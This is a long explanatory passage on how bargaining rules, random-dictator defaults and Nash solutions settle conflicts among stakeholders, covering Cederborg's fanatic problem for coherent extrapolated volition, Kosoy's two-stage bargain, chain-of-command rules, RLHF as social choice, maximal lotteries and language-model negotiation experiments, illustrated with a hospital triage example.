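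Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found almost the opposite. They tested 12 models on cases in which one of two kidney patients had harmed their own health, for example by heavy drinking. The models' ratings of that patient's responsibility for the behaviour averaged 4.43 on a five-point scale, against 4.42 for people's ratings. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, but the models usually chose to decide at random, and their explanations described letting the behaviour count as unfair. Letting the models reason at length before answering did not bring their allocations closer to people's, and if anything made them more likely to randomise.

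Newer models may be more likely to use chance, but the questions also differed. The 2026 cases drew attention to blame by describing a patient losing the kidney because of bad habits, while the 2025 cases listed drinking alongside other facts. The 2026 option also referred to deciding randomly rather than flipping a coin, a change in wording that more than doubled support among Keren and Teigen's students. The earlier questions about responsibility don't seem to explain the result, since Hosseini and colleagues found much the same pattern when they asked each question separately.

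A health service shouldn't let a language model decide whether a dispute calls for a lottery, because the answer may change with the model or with how the question is worded. It also shouldn't let the model make the draw. Dickerson and colleagues cite research showing that language models fail to randomise even in games such as rock-paper-scissors, so the random number has to come from another source.

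## When a stakeholder wants others to be harmed

A random ballot gives nobody a reason to lie about their favourite option, but someone's honest favourite may be terrible for everyone else. In the triage example, the worst outcome for either group is that the service adopts the other group's favourite rule. But some people want others to suffer, and this can give them great power over a bargain whose default is a random dictator. Researchers noticed this danger in a proposal for guiding a very powerful AI system. The proposal borrowed its bargaining procedure from work on moral uncertainty.

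### Delegates who bargain as if chance will decide

In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) suggests that a person who is unsure which moral theory is true should imagine a parliament. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

Under ordinary majority voting, one theory's delegates could ignore all the others if they held 51 per cent of the votes. Bostrom prevents this by having the delegates believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which gives them a reason to bargain even with small parties. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, so the person never has to act on a less popular option picked by chance.

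Suppose the two triage groups have 55 and 45 delegates. If they can't agree, each delegate votes for their group's favourite, and they all expect a lottery with a 55 per cent chance of A and a 45 per cent chance of B. This lottery is worth 5.5 to the first group and 4.5 to the second. Both prefer C, which is worth 6 to each, so they all vote for it. If the first group's delegates had known how the parliament really decides, they would have voted for A and won.

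In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea further by letting delegates trade votes on one question for votes on another and propose new compromises. They avoid the name "random dictator" because delegates bargain before they vote, so many ballots may be for a compromise. But the delegates still expect a random dictator lottery if the bargaining fails, so that lottery is their default.

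Newberry and Ord argue that the parliament resists fanaticism. When a person averages the values that different theories assign to an action, a very improbable theory can dominate if it assigns enormous stakes. One example is a theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a human. In the parliament, a theory's number of delegates depends only on its probability, so it gains no influence by assigning high stakes to more decisions.

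### From moral theories to people

In 2016, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the parliamentary model to a group of people in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. Coherent extrapolated volition is his proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do if its designers could reliably give it any goal. The AI would work out what everyone now alive would want if they knew what it knows, had considered all the arguments and understood themselves better. It would then act on the wishes most of them shared.

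Some of those wishes would conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of two people who ask for juice when you can bring only one kind. He says you should look for a kind that both like. If there isn't one, you should find a kind that one of them likes and the other doesn't mind, and flip a coin or do something similar to decide which of them gets a kind they like.

For larger conflicts, he points to the parliamentary model, which lets a small group win on the matters it cares about most. He expects that a minority strongly opposed to animal cruelty could prevent it, since most people would gain little from it.

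Cederborg (2023) shows in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that the same procedure can give power to a minority that wants cruelty. He assumes that every person has a delegate who represents them perfectly.

1. A few fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves to suffer as much as possible. They are not bluffing to get a better deal.
2. The delegates think chance will settle the vote, so the fanatics' delegates see some prospect of this maximum punishment and will vote for it unless they get a better offer.
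3. The heretics' delegates also believe that those few votes might win. They would rather accept a lesser punishment for certain than run even a small risk of the maximum.
4. The fanatics, too, prefer a lesser punishment that is nearly certain to a small chance of the maximum.
5. Both sides therefore agree to vote for the lesser punishment.

The lesser punishment can still be horrific, as long as a clever AI could think of something far worse.

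This doesn't contradict Newberry and Ord's point, because the fanatics' power comes from how much the others fear punishment, not from how much they themselves care about it. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg adds that the more harm a person wants to inflict, the more they can demand for giving it up. He thinks people overlooked the problem because it hardly matters for moral theories. A theory could in principle call for harming another theory, but it would be surprising if anyone found it plausible. Among billions of people, however, some are certain to want to harm others.

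### How much the fanatics can demand

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added in 2023. He supposes that 1 per cent of people would impose an outcome worth −100 to the rest, whose own best outcome is worth 1 to them. If the rest agree among themselves, their default is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

They would slightly prefer an outcome worth nothing to them over this, so they would let the 1 per cent use all the world's resources as they liked in exchange for not being harmed. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use a random dictator as the default. He adds that anyone who might miss this point, possibly including himself, isn't reliably clever enough to carry out his proposal.

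The calculation shows what the rest would accept, but not what they would have to give up, which depends on what else the fanatics would accept and how the two sides choose among the acceptable deals. Suppose 99 of 100 people have the same preferences and the other is a fanatic, with the following invented utilities.

| Option | Each of the 99 | The fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| The 99 get their best outcome | 1 | 0 |
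| The fanatic controls all resources but harms nobody | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lesser punishment | −10 | 0.9 |
| Maximum punishment | −100 | 1 |

The fanatic's default is a 1 per cent chance of the maximum punishment, which is worth 0.01 to him. He values a lottery with a 2 per cent chance of controlling all resources and a 98 per cent chance of the others' best outcome equally. He would therefore accept any chance of control above 2 per cent, while the other 99 stakeholders would accept even the certainty that he gets control. If he could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, he could demand certain control of all resources.

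The Nash solution for all 100 people gives the fanatic control with a probability of only about 3 per cent, and the other 99 keep about 97 per cent of the value of their best outcome. On Yudkowsky's figures, then, the fanatic can take the entire future only if the bargaining rule strongly favours him.

The Nash solution gives less protection if the maximum punishment is worse. The next table varies only how bad that punishment is for the 99.

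| Value of the maximum punishment to each of the 99 | Their default | Nash solution | Value of the solution to each of the 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −0.01 | Their best outcome with probability 0.97, otherwise the fanatic has control | 0.97 |
| −10,000 | −99.01 | The fanatic has control | 0 |
| −1,000,000 | −9,999.01 | Lesser punishment | −10 |

In the last row, the 99 measure every outcome against a default of nearly −10,000. Replacing the fanatic's control with the lesser punishment lowers each one's gain over the default by 10 points, or about 0.1 per cent. Across 99 people, these losses lower the product by about 9 per cent, but the switch raises the fanatic's gain from 0.49 to 0.89, or by more than 80 per cent. This fits Cederborg's claim that the procedure treats the heretics as almost indifferent between the lesser punishment and the outcome they want most.

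The same problem can arise when the stakes are low. A reader of Cederborg's post suggested a case with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. Suppose a whole cake is worth 5 to anyone who eats it, and part of a cake proportionally less. Four of the people would divide the cake equally. The sadist would eat it all and spank the others, which is worth 10 to him and −9 to each of them.

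If the default is to pick one of the five at random to decide, its expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1 for each of the four and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 for the sadist. He won't accept less than 56 per cent of the cake, and the others would give him all of it to avoid the random pick. The Nash solution gives him about 81 per cent, compared with the 36 per cent he would get if he were greedy but had no interest in spanking.

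In the parliamentary model, people make these concessions to avoid a risk that doesn't exist. The option with the most votes always wins, so the 99 would win if they voted for their favourite. Telling the delegates how the parliament really decides would fix this, but Cederborg points out that any united majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. If 51 per cent thought it would be mildly pleasant for the AI to torture the other 49 per cent, they would have no reason to compromise.

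### Rare people, exclusion and reflection

One possible reply is that people who want others to suffer terribly are too rare to matter. In general, if a fraction p of people would impose an outcome worth −H on the rest, whose best outcome is worth 1, the rest's default is

(1 − p) − pH,

which is below zero when p is greater than 1/(1 + H). With H at 100, the fanatics need to make up just under 1 per cent of the population. If the worst outcome were only as bad as the best is good, they would need more than half. The reply is therefore strong if suffering and happiness are roughly symmetrical, and weak if an AI could create suffering far more intense than any happiness.

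Because utilities reflect choices between lotteries, H also describes how people feel about risk. For one fanatic among 8 billion people to push the default below zero, H would have to be about 8 billion. The others would then have to prefer an outcome with zero utility to a gamble that would almost certainly give them the best outcome but carried a one-in-8-billion risk of the fanatic's preferred outcome. Some people might take that risk, but it is hard to be sure what they would do if the fanatic's outcome were worse than anything they could imagine.

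The designers could also exclude the fanatics. Yudkowsky describes a procedure that does something similar, though he had a different worry, that most of humanity might be selfish enough to approve of slavery. The AI would work out what everyone would want. Better-informed versions of the people who contributed to the project would then vote on whether the result was too horrible to carry out. If they rejected it, the AI would repeat the calculation without anyone who would act alone and with no concern for others if given unchecked power. The contributors would vote again, and if they rejected the second result, the AI would shut down.

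Yudkowsky sees poetic justice in this exclusion, because people who think it is acceptable to act unilaterally can hardly complain when others exclude them unilaterally. But it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has, and it weakens a main reason for including everyone, which is to stop people from fighting over who controls the AI. The exclusion also has to be thorough, because even a few remaining hostile people will have an advantage in the bargaining.

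In more ordinary settings, a designer can exclude options instead of people. A health service doesn't have to consider a rule just because a patient wants smokers to suffer. Excluding options is much harder for an AI with an enormous range of possible actions, because someone would have to describe every kind of harm in advance.

A third reply is that nobody would want such punishments after full reflection. People who believe that heretics deserve eternal torment may hold factual beliefs they would give up if they knew more. But Cederborg's argument holds if even a few of them would keep their views. Many people think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and it isn't obvious that learning more facts would change this. Designers who define reflection so that it always removes such views are still excluding the fanatics. The reply also doesn't apply to a system that acts on the preferences people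 express today.

### Ignoring unwelcome preferences about a person

Cederborg proposes changing which preferences count. Suppose Steve is one of the people whose wishes guide the AI. The AI would ignore any preference about Steve unless the preference expressed concern for his well-being or he would approve of the AI considering it. The same rule would protect everyone else.

The fanatics' delegates could then no longer ask for punishment, so the others would have no reason to make concessions to them. In the cake example, the sadist's wish to spank people wouldn't count, and his share would fall from 81 to 36 per cent. He would still benefit from being greedy, because the rule still counts his preferences about his own cake.

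It is hard to tell whether a preference is about the person who holds it or about someone else. Suppose a patient wants the health service to treat smokers last. If she wants to punish them, her preference is about them and the rule excludes it. If she wants a shorter wait for herself, her preference seems to be about her, even though she supports the same policy. People who want to harm others would have good reason to describe their preferences as being about themselves.

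The exception for well-being creates another loophole. An inquisitor might sincerely believe that torture will save a heretic's soul. If the AI accepts his idea of well-being, he can still demand torture. If the AI rejects it, the designers have to choose a different one.

The rule could also exclude reasonable wishes. A victim may want her attacker to go to prison, and he is unlikely to approve. Her wish to be safe would still count, but her belief that he deserves prison might not.

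Cederborg considers some protection of this kind necessary, but not sufficient, for a safe proposal. He also recognises that it changes the project's aim, because an AI that gives each person a say over preferences that concern them no longer simply does what the group wants.

### Allowing only changes that harm nobody

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as Davidad, discussed a different restriction with Cederborg. In his version, the random dictator may choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. Torturing heretics would make them worse off than in that world, so no dictator could choose it.

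A status quo default gives everyone a veto. Imagine two fanatics, Gregg and Jeff, who define heresy differently, so that at least one of them condemns each person alive. Both would rather have no AI in charge than one that leaves heretics unpunished. An AI that punishes people is worse than the status quo for those it punishes, and an AI that doesn't is worse for Gregg and Jeff, so no AI is a Pareto improvement. In his 2025 post, Cederborg argues that this would always happen in a very large group, because whatever the AI did, including nothing, would make things worse for someone.

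That conclusion depends on some people refusing every possible trade. Suppose one fanatic and nine other people can share 20 extra slices of cake. Everyone gains 1 point for each slice they eat, but the fanatic also loses 1 point for each slice anyone else gets. If he gets eleven slices and the others get one each, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 points and each of the others gains 1. The division is very unequal, but everyone is better off than before.

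Most hostile people may be open to such trades, since they already live and do business with people they condemn. Cederborg replies that some people have moral commitments they wouldn't give up for anything in return. One such person is enough to block an agreement if somebody else objects to being punished.

If no Pareto improvement exists and the status quo continues, at least the AI hasn't tortured anyone. But two people out of 8 billion would have kept everyone else from benefiting, even if the AI could have cured most diseases. The designers could ignore the objections of people who refuse every trade, but people who are just barely willing to accept one would then have the bargaining advantage.

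### Bargaining twice

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a construction that first sets aside people's preferences about one another and later brings them back. She starts from a default in which everyone dies, because she expects this if nobody builds an aligned superintelligence.

Even that default can allow an unpopular person to be treated badly, as long as his life is better than death. Suppose four people dislike a fifth, and death is worth 0 to all five. If the AI leaves him alone, each of the five has a life worth 6. If it humiliates him, his life is worth 1 and the others' lives are worth 10 each. Without lotteries, the Nash solution is to humiliate him, because 1 × 10⁴ = 10,000 is greater than 6⁵ = 7,776.

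Kosoy's first step is to adjust everyone's utilities. With two users, let x₁ and x₂ stand for everything each of them experiences in their life, and let y stand for everything else they care about that neither experiences directly. The first user's utility is u₁(x₁, x₂, y), and the adjusted version is

(D₁u₁)(x₁, x₂, y) = the maximum of u₁(x₁, x₂′, y) over all possible x₂′.

The operator D₁ keeps the first user's own experiences and y, but replaces the second user's experiences with whichever ones the first user would like best. The adjusted utility therefore doesn't depend on what actually happens to the second user. Kosoy calls this "denosing", because it removes nosy preferences. With more users, D₁ replaces the experiences of all the others with whichever combination the first user would like best.

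The bargain then has two stages.

1. The AI finds a bargaining solution using the adjusted utilities, with everyone's death as the default.
2. It calculates what that solution is worth to each user in their original utilities. These values become the default for a second bargain, which uses the original utilities throughout.

In the example, the four hostile people each have an adjusted utility of 10 whether or not the AI humiliates the unpopular man, because this utility is calculated as if he were humiliated in both cases. He cares only about his own life, so his utilities remain 6 if he is left alone and 1 if he is humiliated. The product of the five utilities is now 6 × 10⁴ = 60,000 for leaving him alone and 10,000 for humiliating him, so the first bargain leaves him alone. This gives each of the five people an original utility of 6. The second bargain can't humiliate him because that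 would leave him with 1, below his new default of 6.

The second stage lets preferences about other people count when everyone benefits. Suppose Alice and Bob each have something in their own life that they hardly care about but the other finds very upsetting. The first bargain ignores these objections, but in the second they can agree to give up both things.

This approach treats preferences about others more flexibly than Cederborg's rule, but it has its own problems. Some people would rather everyone died than let any suffering continue, so they would reject almost any agreement in the first bargain. Kosoy is willing to use a stronger adjustment for them, which also replaces y with whatever they would like best. But the designers would have to decide who gets this adjustment. If they applied it to everyone, nobody's preferences about y would count in the first bargain.

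People could also falsely claim that a tolerable outcome was worse than death, so that the bargain couldn't select it. If too many did this, there might be no outcome left to agree on. Kosoy suggests giving each user an AI lawyer so that skilled negotiators have no advantage, but a lawyer who serves a client's interests has the same reason to lie as the client.

One person's experiences also cannot always be separated from another's. A user might want to experience every detail of another person's suffering, which could require the AI to create a suffering copy of that person. The adjustment would preserve this wish because it keeps the user's own experiences fixed. Kosoy hopes a more advanced mathematical theory can exclude such cases. Her construction also does not directly protect new people whom the AI creates, because only people alive when the AI starts are users. She accepts that someone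 could create people to dominate, but considers this better than human extinction.

The adjustment also doesn't remove ordinary conflicts of interest. After the AI sets aside any wish to punish smokers, non-smokers would still have a reason to support putting smokers last on the waiting list if it shortened their own wait.

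## How present AI systems settle a single choice

Developers of present AI systems settle conflicts between stakeholders by ranking the parties by authority and by training the systems on scores that pool many people's preferences. These methods are simpler than the proposals for guarding against hostile stakeholders, which concern AI systems that nobody has built. A few research projects use bargaining, with a disagreement point that the designers choose.

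### Orders of authority

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version contains a "chain of command", under which the model should obey users and developers (the companies that build products on it), except when an instruction falls into certain categories that call for a refusal or a limited, safe answer.

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. If a user asks for help making a bomb, OpenAI's safety rules prevail. But a user's request to be made fun of generally prevails over OpenAI's rule against abuse, because OpenAI has given that rule a lower level than a user's request.

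OpenAI uses the word "defaults" for rules that a single user or developer can override. In bargaining theory, by contrast, the default is the disagreement point, which stays in force until every party agrees to leave it.

If the health service is the developer and writes rule A into its triage system's instructions, a patient who asks for rule B won't get it, no matter how strongly they feel or whether a good compromise exists. This has some advantages, since nobody gains by exaggerating and patients know who is responsible for the rule.

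But an order of authority only helps when the conflicting instructions come from different levels. If both groups of patients rank as users, it gives no reason to prefer one group's rule to the other's. The service could give one group more authority, or it could leave the decision to a manager who ranks above both, but the manager would still have to choose fairly between A, B and C.

### One score for everyone

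Much of a language model's behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two responses they prefer, over many pairs. The developer uses their answers to fit a reward model that scores responses, then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores.

The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the probability of someone preferring x to y is

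σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

and r is the score. Everyone has the same r, so the model treats disagreement between people as noise.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on what happens when scores are fitted to comparisons from people who really disagree. With unlimited comparisons, and if each option can take any score, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, which is how often each option beats a randomly drawn alternative.

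Suppose three equal-sized groups of patients compare three new triage rules, X, Y and Z. Suppose also that one point is worth the same to every group, which is unusual.

| Rule | First group | Second group | Third group | Average | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.67 | 2/3 |
| Y | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1/2 |
| Z | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 1/3 |

If everyone picks the rule they prefer in each comparison, the fitted scores are about 0.47 for X, 0 for Y and −0.47 for Z. X wins because two thirds of the patients prefer it to each alternative, although Y is worth 9 to every patient. The third group's strong objection to X counts no more than a mild one. If X were worth 8 to that group instead of 0, X would have the highest average, but the comparisons and the scores would be the same.

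Many developers discard even more information. Halpern and colleagues report that several prominent systems replace a split vote on two responses with the majority's answer before fitting the scores. The data are then the same whether the minority was 1 per cent or 49 per cent.

But pooled scores don't always favour a majority. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda count tends to reward options that are broadly acceptable, and critics complain that it prefers bland responses to distinctive ones. If the two original groups of patients compare rules A, B, C and Q, the compromise C wins four of its six comparisons, A and B win three each, and Q wins two. But C leads only because Q is on the list. Without Q, A, B and C tie, each winning two of four comparisons.

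This sensitivity to the list of options matters more for language models than for committees, because a model can produce dozens of versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that adding near-copies of one response can change the scores of the others. A proposed remedy gives a response less weight if many others resemble it, but someone still has to define similarity, as with near-duplicate triage rules.

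Real reward models also calculate every score from the same parameters, so raising one score may raise or lower others. Halpern and colleagues describe theorems showing that a reward model can then score y above x even when everyone prefers x. This violates Pareto optimality, which nearly every bargaining rule and voting method satisfies.

#### The original model is not a disagreement point

RLHF does have something that resembles a default. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving far from the version they started with, called the reference model. In the ideal case, if the reference model gives response y a probability p₀(y), training changes it to a probability proportional to

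p₀(y) × e^(k × r(y)),

where a larger k means a weaker penalty.

If the reference model picks X, Y and Z with equal probability, training with k = 1 raises the probability of X to about 50 per cent and lowers Y to 31 per cent and Z to 19 per cent. With k = 10, the probability of X rises to 99 per cent. The third group's expected utility is 6.3 under the reference model, 4.7 with k = 1 and 0.1 with k = 10.

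A disagreement point would prevent this, because the third group could refuse any change that left it with less than 6.3. Y is the only one of the three rules that every group prefers to the reference model's lottery. The penalty in RLHF limits how far the model moves from the reference model, but the move can still leave a group worse off.

### How much average utility training can lose

Even someone who cares only about average utility has reason to worry about pooled scores. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss by a training method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility a model could achieve to the average the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

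In this model, each user assigns each option a utility u between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The larger β is, the more closely choices follow utilities. If β is 5, a user who values one option at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3 per cent of the time.

Some loss is unavoidable because comparisons understate strong preferences. Suppose β is 5, and about 20 per cent of users value option a at 1 and every other option at 0. The remaining 80 per cent value a at 0 and every other option at 0.1. When users compare a with another option, the minority choose a with probability 0.993 and the majority with probability 0.378, so a wins half the time. The other options also win half their comparisons with one another. The overall results therefore don't distinguish a from the other options, even though its average utility is about 0.20 and theirs is about 0.08.

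The minority in this example cares ten times as much as the majority, but its choices are only about four times as far from a coin toss (0.493 versus 0.122).

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

when there are many options. At β = 5 this is about 2.5. For RLHF without a penalty for leaving the reference model, they prove an upper limit equal to the square of that number, or about 6.4.

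When training limits how far the model can move from a reference model, RLHF can do far worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially with β. In the paper's example, a large majority loves option c, slightly likes a and gets nothing from b, which only a tiny minority wants. Most comparisons involve c, and in these the minority's rare but confident votes for b over c outweigh the majority's slight preference for a over b, so b gets a higher score than a. This would be harmless if the model could choose c, but the reference model almost never produces c and the limit keeps it rare. Training therefore selects b over a, although a is much better on average.

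That example needs a large mismatch between the options people compare and the options the reference model produces. A careful developer could try to make the two match, and Gölz and colleagues do not settle how badly RLHF can do in that case.

One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest distortion the theorem allows, with or without the limit. It is named after the Nash equilibrium of a game between two models and is unrelated to the Nash bargaining solution. Low distortion doesn't make a method fair to minorities, since the option with the highest average value may still be worth 0 to someone.

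### Lotteries that follow the majority

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows that Nash learning approximates an older voting rule called maximal lotteries, and recommends this rule as a target for alignment.

The rule starts with majority margins. The margin M(x, y) is the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. In an imaginary game, two players each pick an option, and the first player wins the margin of her option over the other's. A maximal lottery is a way of picking at random that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. In symbols, it is a list of probabilities p such that

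Σ p(x) q(y) M(x, y) ≥ 0

for every other lottery q, where the sum covers all pairs of options.

If one option beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, the maximal lottery always selects it. When the majority preferences form a cycle, the lottery chooses at random among several options. Suppose three people rank three colours, best first, as red, blue, green; green, red, blue; and blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. The only maximal lottery gives each colour a one-third chance.

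With only two options, majority preferences can't form a circle. If 55 per cent of patients prefer A to B and the rest prefer B, A's margin is 0.1 and the maximal lottery picks A with certainty, whereas a random ballot would give B a 45 per cent chance. If the patients divide equally, the margin is 0 and every lottery is maximal, including those that pick A or B with certainty, so the rule doesn't determine which to pick.

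Adding a compromise, C, doesn't change this. If the larger group has 55 per cent of the patients, a majority also prefers A to C, so A still wins. X also wins in the example with three groups, since two thirds of the patients prefer it to either alternative. Maximal lotteries give a minority no default to fall back on.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, which they trained to name a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from an imaginary population in which two fifths ranked the colours red, green, blue and three fifths ranked them blue, red, green. For five people split this way, the Borda scores are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green.

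| Population | RLHF | Training towards a maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Red, blue and green, with a majority for blue | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same people without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Preferences in a circle | One colour, green in this run | Each colour about a third of the time |

Maura-Rivero and colleagues count the first result against RLHF because blue is most people's favourite. Someone looking for a compromise might disagree, because blue is the last choice of two people in five, while everyone ranks red first or second. Fallback bargaining would therefore select red. It is harder to defend RLHF's switch from blue to red when green, which hardly anyone wants, is added to the list.

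### Matching the spread of opinion

A developer can also train a model to give each answer as often as people in some population give it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this distributional pluralism and distinguishes it from Overton pluralism, in which a model presents the range of reasonable views, and steerable pluralism, in which it adopts a particular viewpoint on request. Only a distributional model produces a choice by itself, because a list of views leaves the health service without a rule to adopt, and someone has to choose the viewpoint for a steerable model.

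If 60 per cent of patients favour A and 40 per cent favour B, a distributional model picks A 60 per cent of the time. This is equivalent to a random ballot, so the model never picks a compromise that is nobody's favourite. The paper also stresses that developers have to say whose judgements they are matching. The odds for A might be quite different if the model matched the whole country instead of the service's patients.

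A model that draws a new answer each time anyone asks is a poor lottery for a binding decision, because a manager who wants B can keep asking until it appears. The chance of getting B within five attempts is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. If the system queries the model separately for each patient, it will apply different rules to similar patients.

Training on human answers may not reproduce the spread of opinion. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) compares people's and language models' judgements about whether a share of some goods is fair. Training the models on human answers brought them closer to people mainly by making them give the most common answer. The paper attributes this partly to the small amount of human data available. A triage model with the same fault would always answer A, which would match most patients but give the other 40 per cent no chance of getting the answer they prefer.

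### Training with a disagreement point

Some researchers build a bargain into training. Han and colleagues' income predictor uses a baseline and also gives each group an ideal point, the result that group would get from a model designed for it alone. This makes their method a version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

Nash-MTL uses the Nash product instead. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a version for language models that treats several reward functions as the parties to a bargain. At each training step, the bargain determines a small change d to the model's parameters. The utility of this change for reward m is about g_m · d, where g_m is the gradient of that reward, meaning the direction that raises it fastest.

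As *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) explains, the disagreement point in this kind of bargain is zero, which means leaving the parameters as they are. Maximising the product of the gains gives, apart from the size of the step,

d = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + α_ng_n, where α_m × (g_m · d) = 1 for every m.

Each reward's weight is therefore the inverse of its gain. If a developer multiplies one reward by ten, its gradient becomes ten times as long and its weight falls to a tenth, so the change to the model is the same, as Nash's scale invariance requires.

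Bargaining theory suits this setting well because small parameter changes can be mixed in any proportion and a developer can carry out the default by leaving the model unchanged. However, the model produced by each step becomes the disagreement point for the next, so how the total gain is divided among the rewards may depend on the path that training takes. The version for language models also approximates the weights and limits their size, so a step may not improve every reward.

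The parties may be reward functions that measure qualities such as accuracy or politeness, rather than people, and in *Expert Merging* they are components of a neural network. If a developer wants to protect groups of patients, each group needs a separate reward function fitted to its members' preferences.

*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) takes the default from competition. Its method has two phases. In the first, the objectives compete until they reach an equilibrium, with a loss of δ_i for objective i. The second phase looks for parameters θ that improve on this result for every objective, by minimising

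−Σ log(δ_i − f_i(θ)),

where f_i is the new loss. This again maximises the Nash product. The default corresponds to the outcome when everyone acts in their own interests, so an objective that does well in the competition starts the bargain from a stronger position.

Training can also maximise a Nash product without anyone intending it. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies models repeatedly retrained on their own outputs, which are selected to suit two different preferences. If one preference has a weight of q and the two favour very different outputs, the model ends up producing the first kind with probability q, which maximises the weighted Nash product. In simulations with q between 0.1 and 0.9, the match to this result was exact when the two kinds of output were far apart and less close when they were near each other. A lottery with probability q is also what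 the Nash solution gives for two opposed options when the default is each party's worst outcome.

*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) proposes building Nash or egalitarian objectives directly into reward models, but the usual data may not be enough for this. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two options from one evenly split between strong opposite preferences. With two comparisons per person, a developer can sometimes recover the distribution of preferences, but only under assumptions about how people choose.

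### Vetoes in simulated negotiations

Language models can also negotiate on behalf of the parties. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) has two copies of a model take on conflicting personas and talk until a judge decides they have settled on one concrete solution, then trains one copy on the outcome. A developer could use such a model to look for a triage rule that both groups accept, but would still have to decide what happens if the talks fail.

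*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) makes that outcome explicit. A language model played three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One asked for a plan, another chose the only plan to go to a vote, and all three voted. If any voted no, each group received a fallback payoff.

In an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, and each harmed one group. Under unanimity, which gave each group a veto, only two offers passed, and both benefited everyone. The veto protected every group from losses, as a disagreement point should, but nearly every game ended in the fallback.

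The main experiment used a different model, Qwen3-Next-80B, to examine why agreements fail. Two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone, so a proposer picking at random would have offered one half the time. The representative at risk of a loss always asked for such a plan, but the groups agreed on one in only 6 of 60 games. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan, they agreed on one in 31 of 60.

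The failures came from the proposer, which kept choosing plans that someone was bound to reject. Across both versions, the voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and on each of the other 83 the representative of the losing group voted no. Even when the counts were displayed, the proposer did no better than random choice. A health service that used such negotiators would often end up with its default, even when the list included an agreement that both groups preferred.

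### Which compromise people choose

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether the Nash product matches people's sense of a good compromise. They asked people in the United States to imagine that a health department wanted their views on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. The proposals shortened waiting times or journeys, lowered the cost of a visit, or lengthened lives. Participants picked the "best compromise".

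In one scenario, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts, in dollars.

| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum is highest for proposal two, while the Nash product is highest for proposal three. When benefits could only be 1, 51 or 101, Moore and colleagues found such conflicts in 162 of 19,657 scenarios, or about 0.8 per cent. When benefits could be any whole number from 1 to 101, conflicts occurred in about 17 per cent of scenarios.

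When the two rules disagreed, people who saw only the numbers chose the Nash option in 116 of 216 answers (54 per cent) and the option with the largest sum in 37 (17 per cent). Other participants also saw charts showing the sum as an area, the product as a volume, or both. Their support for the Nash option ranged from 67 to 76 per cent. Even the charts that showed the sum made people more likely to choose the Nash option. It was also more popular than the options chosen by two other rules, one that helps the worst-off group and one that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the sum.

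The result for people without charts is less secure than it looks. When both rules recommended the same proposal, they chose it in only 56 of 132 answers (42 per cent), compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Many apparently found the numbers hard to use. The participants were also a select group, since only a fifth of applicants passed the qualifying test on reading charts.

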